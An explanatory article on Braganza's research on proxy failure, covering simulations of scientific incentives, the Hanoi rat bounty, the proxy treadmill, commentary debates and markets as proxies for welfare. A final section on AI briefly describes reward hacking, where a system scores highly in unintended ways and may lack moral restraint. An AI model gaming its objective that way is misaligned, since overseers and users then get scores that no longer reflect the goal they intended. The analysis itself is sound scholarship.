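For t = 10, g = k = 1 and γ = 45°, the resulting proxy score is 8.5 at θ = 0°, 8.9 at about 11° and 6.0 at 45°. Selection for the highest score therefore favours practices near 11° over purely proxy-oriented ones. Without intrinsic motivation, the score is highest at 0°, so practices drift all the way there.

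Braganza calls the end state "lock-in". The agents value the goal and know how little they contribute to it, but an agent that moved closer to the goal on its own would fall behind. Even stronger competition leaves their practices about the same, but they become unhappier and work less.

The halt is more robust than the optimum. It persisted in the straight-line version, under another selection rule, and when agents cared only about winning or losing. Lock-in weakened but did not disappear when Braganza let agents choose their practices as well as their effort. They ended up about twice as far from the proxy, and the simplified calculation gives exactly twice the angle, 22.5°.

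All these checks keep the intrinsic motivation fixed, and the result depends on that assumption. Braganza acknowledges that such motivation can be fickle and that people differ in it. If years of competition wore it down, practices would start to drift again. The agents also share one goal and know exactly how much they contribute to it, whereas real scientists disagree about what good research is. A researcher who believes that many small exploratory studies advance knowledge fastest would take pride in a practice that the model counts as a move towards the proxy, so her motivation would not keep her from adopting it.

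Braganza points out that a halt partway fits Smaldino and McElreath's survey of published sample sizes better than their simulation does. This is fair evidence for some restraining force, but it does not show that the force is motivation. In his 2020 paper, he had suggested another possible force, the minimum sample sizes that editors and reviewers enforce.

### Generalization bias

Small samples do more harm when researchers draw broad conclusions from them. In *Generalization bias in science* (2022), Uwe Peters, Alexander Krauss and Braganza argued that scientists tend to do this because the mind generalizes by default. In their view, scientists often extend a finding beyond the people they studied without noticing that they lack the evidence. This differs from the usual view that researchers first judge how far their data apply and then word their conclusions to match.

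They based this on existing findings from across the cognitive sciences and ran no new experiment on scientists, so it remained unclear how strong the bias is in working researchers. If they are right, better incentives alone would not stop overgeneralization, because it comes partly from a habit of thought. They recommended adding techniques that help researchers notice and correct it.

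## The argument across disciplines, the economy and AI

Braganza's models describe people who compete for posts, money or status. John and colleagues, including Braganza, argued more broadly that one mechanism explains why measures fail in governments and companies, as well as in brains, animals and machine learning.

Yohan John builds computational models of the brain circuits that link thinking and emotion. Leigh Caldwell directs a research consultancy and works on cognitive economics, including how people respond to prices. Dakota McCoy studies evolution, including the conflicts of interest between mother and embryo during pregnancy. They and Braganza met almost weekly for over three years before they felt sure they were talking about the same things.

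*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which published the article, invites other researchers to comment on its main articles. In May 2024, almost a year after the article went online, the journal published 20 commentaries by 35 authors. Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) replied in *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*.

### One mechanism for many cases

The article opens in Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials feared the plague and paid rat catchers for every dead rat. When the corpses piled up, the officials paid one cent per tail instead and opened the scheme to all residents. People handed in thousands of tails, but soon live rats without tails were seen, perhaps because catchers had spared them so that they would breed. Some residents also began to farm rats. When the scheme ended, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

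John and colleagues describe every case in the same four terms. A regulator pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting agents, and judges them by a proxy. None of these roles requires a mind:

| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents | Rat tails |
| Addiction | The brain's system for ranking behaviours | The person's well-being | Neural representations of actions | Dopamine signals |
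| Peacocks | Peahens | Healthy offspring | Peacocks | Showy tails |
| Marsupial birth | Mother | Healthy offspring | Newborns | Speed in reaching a teat |

They argue that a pressure towards proxy failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised without serving the goal. In Hanoi, killing a rat served both the proxy and the goal. Blocking up sewers would have served only the goal and earned no money, while farming rats raised the proxy and harmed the goal. Rewarding the proxy encourages every action that raises it, and the actions that do nothing for the goal are often the easiest.

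Addiction shows how this can happen without anyone cheating. Dopamine helps the brain estimate what an action is worth. Many drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain strengthens the connections that represent drug use, whatever the drug does to the person. Repeated use also makes the brain less sensitive to dopamine. The user then needs larger doses, and other activities lose their appeal. Braganza and his co-authors believe that nobody had previously described a brain process in terms of Goodhart's law.

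### What limits the failure, and the proxy treadmill

John and colleagues write that some proxies have such a close causal link to the goal that agents can hardly fake them, and that others remain informative even as everyone's scores rise. A regulator that relies on a bad proxy may also lose to rivals, which limits how far the proxy can diverge from the goal.

Employers can also base less of a worker's pay on the measure. In economists' models of pay, the easier a measure is to distort, the less weight it should generally get. This helps explain why so many companies pay fixed wages.

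In his commentary, the management scholar Mihnea Moldoveanu gives an example of such distortion. A saleswoman earns 10% on the first million dollars of sales in a quarter, 15% on the second million and 20% on anything above that. She expects to make $4 million in sales in a year. If she spreads the sales evenly, she earns $400,000. If she closes them all in one quarter, she earns $650,000, although the company has sold no more. A flat rate would remove this opportunity, but Moldoveanu argues that someone who knows the job better than her boss will usually find another. Braganza and colleagues accept that such gaps in expertise matter, but point out that proxies also fail where the agents have no expertise, as in natural selection.

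When a proxy starts to fail, the regulator may demand more of it or add a new one, and agents then learn to exploit the new requirement. McCoy and the biologist David Haig named this arms race the "proxy treadmill" in 2020. In their main example, from early pregnancy, the mother's body once used luteinizing hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, and mothers evolved to require more. Embryos now make enormous amounts of their hormone, in a form that lasts longer in the blood.

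The treadmill makes signals unstable, larger and more elaborate. In education, grades rise and universities start to ask for extracurricular activities as well. The treadmill is also hard to leave. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation on its own, no other university followed, students began to rank Princeton lower, and it abandoned the policy. This resembles the lock-in in Braganza's simulation, where an agent that moved towards the goal on its own fell behind. However, the simulation kept the proxy fixed, so it cannot show whether a drift that stops under one set of rules would start again when the regulator changes them.

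### What a comparison of cases can establish

The article's main table lists two dozen examples of proxy failure, from monetary policy to plant embryos. The authors chose them because they fit the pattern, so the table can't show how often proxies fail, or whether failure is more likely in complex systems, which the authors admit is still an untested hypothesis. The cases also vary in quality. One, which the authors call apocryphal, concerns a Soviet factory that made masses of useless tiny nails when planners counted nails, and a single giant one when they weighed them.

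The comparison shows that proxy failure doesn't require human cunning, because similar patterns appear where nobody intends anything. It gives weaker support to the claim of a single mechanism. Cases can fit the same four terms and still have different causes, just as many unrelated processes follow the same growth curve. Braganza and his co-authors concede that existing mathematical models apply to particular fields, and that they don't know what a general one would look like. A better test would select proxies before anyone knew their outcomes, and check whether those with higher stakes and more ways to cheat diverged further from their goals.

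Several commentaries offered examples in which a proxy had been poor from the start. Braganza and colleagues responded by distinguishing "closed" failure, in which the proxy gets worse because people optimize it, from "open" failure, in which it misses the goal for some other reason. They give the example of quotas for women or ethnic minorities, which one commentator had criticized for leaving most discrimination untouched. Wider quotas might help if the only problem is that quotas reach too few people, but relying on them more could make things worse if they provoke a backlash or let institutions feel that they have done enough. The distinction is useful, but it also means that a bad outcome under a proxy doesn't establish the mechanism in the original article without evidence that the proxy was once a better guide.

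### Three objections and the reply

The ecologist Peter Nonacs argued that two of the animal cases are not failures. The first is the peacock's tail. Once most peahens prefer big tails, a peahen that chooses a small-tailed mate will have sons that few females want, so big tails can spread even if they make males less healthy. The tail is then a poor guide to health, but Nonacs argued that a peahen's real evolutionary goal is to have many grandchildren, and a big tail is a good guide to that.

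His second case is the race among newborn marsupials. Some mothers bear more young than they have teats. In one observation, 18 newborn opossums competed for 13. John and colleagues argued that this favours strong forearms at the expense of the rest of the body, so the race becomes a worse test of health. Nonacs answered that a newborn gains nothing from winning if it then dies before it can reproduce. He argued that natural selection should already have balanced winning the race against surviving to reproduce, so the interests of the newborn and its mother align.

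Braganza and colleagues replied that there is no single correct goal. They asked readers to imagine a second population of peafowl in which predators catch any male with a large tail. These peafowl would waste less energy on display and be fitter on average. They also speculated that strong forearms at birth may have kept marsupials from evolving some ways of life, since there are no marsupial whales or bats.

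Nonacs has the better argument about individual animals. Braganza and colleagues make a fair point about populations in their reply, but they also concede that one can always find some goal by which a system has not failed. This weakens the animal cases, because if a critic can remove a failure by choosing another goal, an author can create one in the same way. The officials in Hanoi had said what they wanted, but researchers have to infer what a peahen wants.

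Milind Watve, an independent researcher in Pune, objected that the article hardly covered academia, where he sees worse forms of proxy failure than any it describes:

- Several groups can gain from the same inflated proxy. Journals and authors both benefit from a high impact factor, so neither has much reason to stop its inflation.
- Outsiders can exploit a proxy. Commercial publishers charge authors more for prestigious journals, while adding little to the research.
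- A proxy can replace its goal. Watve argues that diabetes researchers count papers and grants as success although patients have gained little.

Braganza and colleagues replied that they had left out academia because they had already written about it and expected others to raise it. They welcomed the first idea as a general cause of proxy failure and classed the second as open failure. They doubted that the third had fully happened, because so many researchers complain about it. This is a weak defence, since the agents in Braganza's own simulation also know what they are neglecting, yet stay locked in. Scientists who complain still remember the goal, but it may no longer influence who gets a job. Watve's evidence is also weak, since slow progress on diabetes may only mean that the disease is hard to treat.

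The third objection came from the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2024), who pointed out in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* that the article explains how motives work only in the case of addiction. The article mentions unhealthy eating and other bad habits, but treats them the same way. Ordinary goals also win out in the brain because they are rewarding, so the account needs a way to distinguish addiction from a normal preference.

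Ainslie suggests looking at how long the preference lasts. People tend to overvalue rewards that are close, and a drug or strong emotion can briefly make one option more attractive. He would say a proxy has hijacked the brain only if the resulting preference is temporary. Someone who decides every morning not to drink and drinks every evening would meet this test, but someone who never regrets drinking would not.

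The reply discusses other parts of his commentary, such as how a proxy can become a goal in its own right, but does not directly answer this point. That is a missed opportunity, because his test would give the theory a way to identify the goal independently of the failure, which it lacks in the animal cases. The test would not cover everything, though, since a person might have a stable preference for something that ruins her health.

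### Profit and consumption as proxies for welfare

Braganza applies the same reasoning to whole economies. In standard economic theory, profit shows where resources will do people the most good, so total consumption should rise and fall with people's welfare. Braganza regards both profit and consumption as proxies. They can diverge from welfare when prices leave out costs to other people, such as the damage from carbon emissions. Economists call these costs externalities, and a tax on emissions is a standard way to include the damage in the price.

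He and his co-authors grant that markets also limit proxy failure. Suppose a company wants profit, its sales department aims for revenue, and the department judges staff by how many telephone calls they make. Staff may keep calls short to fit in more, and lose sales. If this goes too far, profits fall and managers have a reason to change the measure. If they don't change it, the company may go bankrupt. The Soviet nail factory faced no such check, because it did not need customers who wanted its nails.

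This check keeps a company's internal measures close to profit, but it cannot align profit with welfare, because a company that makes money by harming people can stay in business year after year. In the reply, Braganza and colleagues therefore stress that societies write the rules by which markets select companies, and can change them.

Advertising is the harder case because it may change what people want. Some economists think it mainly informs consumers. John and colleagues describe the opposing view, that companies raise profits by exploiting the brain's own proxies for value, for example with addictive products or websites designed to mislead. If this view is right, purchases are poor evidence of what benefits people.

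Braganza developed this view in a 2022 working paper on "market paternalism". The economist Robert Sugden had asked whether people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles, challenging governments that steer citizens for their own good. In his title, Braganza asks the same about nudges towards consumption. If steering people without their consent is objectionable, companies that do it need a justification too. He continued this work in two 2025 articles on consumption nudging.

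The comparison with government nudges is fair, but it does not establish how much consumption goes against people's own wishes. Some economists hold that whatever people choose reflects their preferences, even when an addict takes a drug, and on that assumption the failure cannot occur. Evidence would have to come from outside the purchase, for instance from what people say they want when nobody is selling to them. In their commentary, Claire Robertson and her colleagues similarly want social media platforms to give more weight to users' stated wishes, since people look at threatening posts that they would rather not see. Braganza and colleagues note that platforms that depend on attention have little reason to do this.

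### AI and the pursuit of bad proxies

Braganza does not appear to have published a paper devoted to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. John and colleagues include AI among their cases but leave a full analysis to others. Braganza's own remarks on AI are in the 2022 paper on proxyeconomics and the 2023 University of Bonn interview.

Braganza considers an AI system's objective function, the formula that scores it in training, to be another proxy. He sees social counterparts to three problems that AI safety researchers study. In reward hacking, a system earns a high score in an unintended way, much as a school can raise test scores by drilling. Side effects are damage to things the objective leaves out, much like pollution that prices don't include. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system when people can't check all its work properly.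 Hiring committees face it when they count papers they have no time to read.

Braganza worries that AI could intensify the pursuit of bad proxies, and that it may lack the moral restraint that sometimes holds people back. A bank clerk, for example, may refuse to open accounts that customers never asked for, even if her bonus depends on it. Braganza's simulation offers some support, because practices drifted all the way to the proxy only when agents had no intrinsic motivation. But the model assumes that people have this restraint, and AI could have it too. Developers can also train systems to act ethically, though they still have to judge the results by some measure, which raises the proxy problem again.

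In one commentary, Tomer Ullman and Sophie Bridgers observe that an engineer who reads an objective function infers the purpose behind it, whereas most machines just optimize the formula. Language models have since become good at working out what a user means, but developers still use scores to train them, so the problem remains. In another commentary, Zeb Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google DeepMind, recommend a variety of AI systems with different objectives. Braganza and colleagues agree that several proxies can slow proxy failure, but add that any combination that ranks options consistently amounts to a single proxy, which agents can exploit in turn. They cite a 2023 study in which learning programs coped better with a changing environment when they pursued several objectives that did not have to agree.

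How much harm a proxy does also depends on its errors. A simple calculation shows this. Suppose that a developer chooses among many options by a proxy score:

proxy score = goal value + error

Let the goal values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent of them and follow either the same bell curve or a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1, which produces extreme values far more often. The average goal value at each proxy score is then:

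| Proxy score | Bell-curve errors | Errors with frequent extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 |

If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, a higher score always means a better option on average, so choosing more strictly by the proxy still helps, even though the goal value averages only half the score. If extreme errors are frequent, the highest scores are mostly due to error, and the option that looks best is hardly better than a random one.

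The proxy overstates the goal in both columns, which fits the claim that some divergence is almost unavoidable. But optimization does not push the goal below its starting point in either column. That happens only when whatever inflates the score also damages the goal, as rat farming did. John and colleagues allow for such differences and note that systems with more extreme outcomes may be more prone to failure. The risk of harm therefore depends on the proxy, and developers can partly estimate it by studying the proxy's errors.

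Such estimates are limited because the calculation assumes a fixed set of options. John and colleagues distinguish this situation from one in which optimization changes the world. Even if Hanoi's officials had studied every rat in the city before announcing the bounty, they would have found no rat farms, because nobody yet had a reason to start one.
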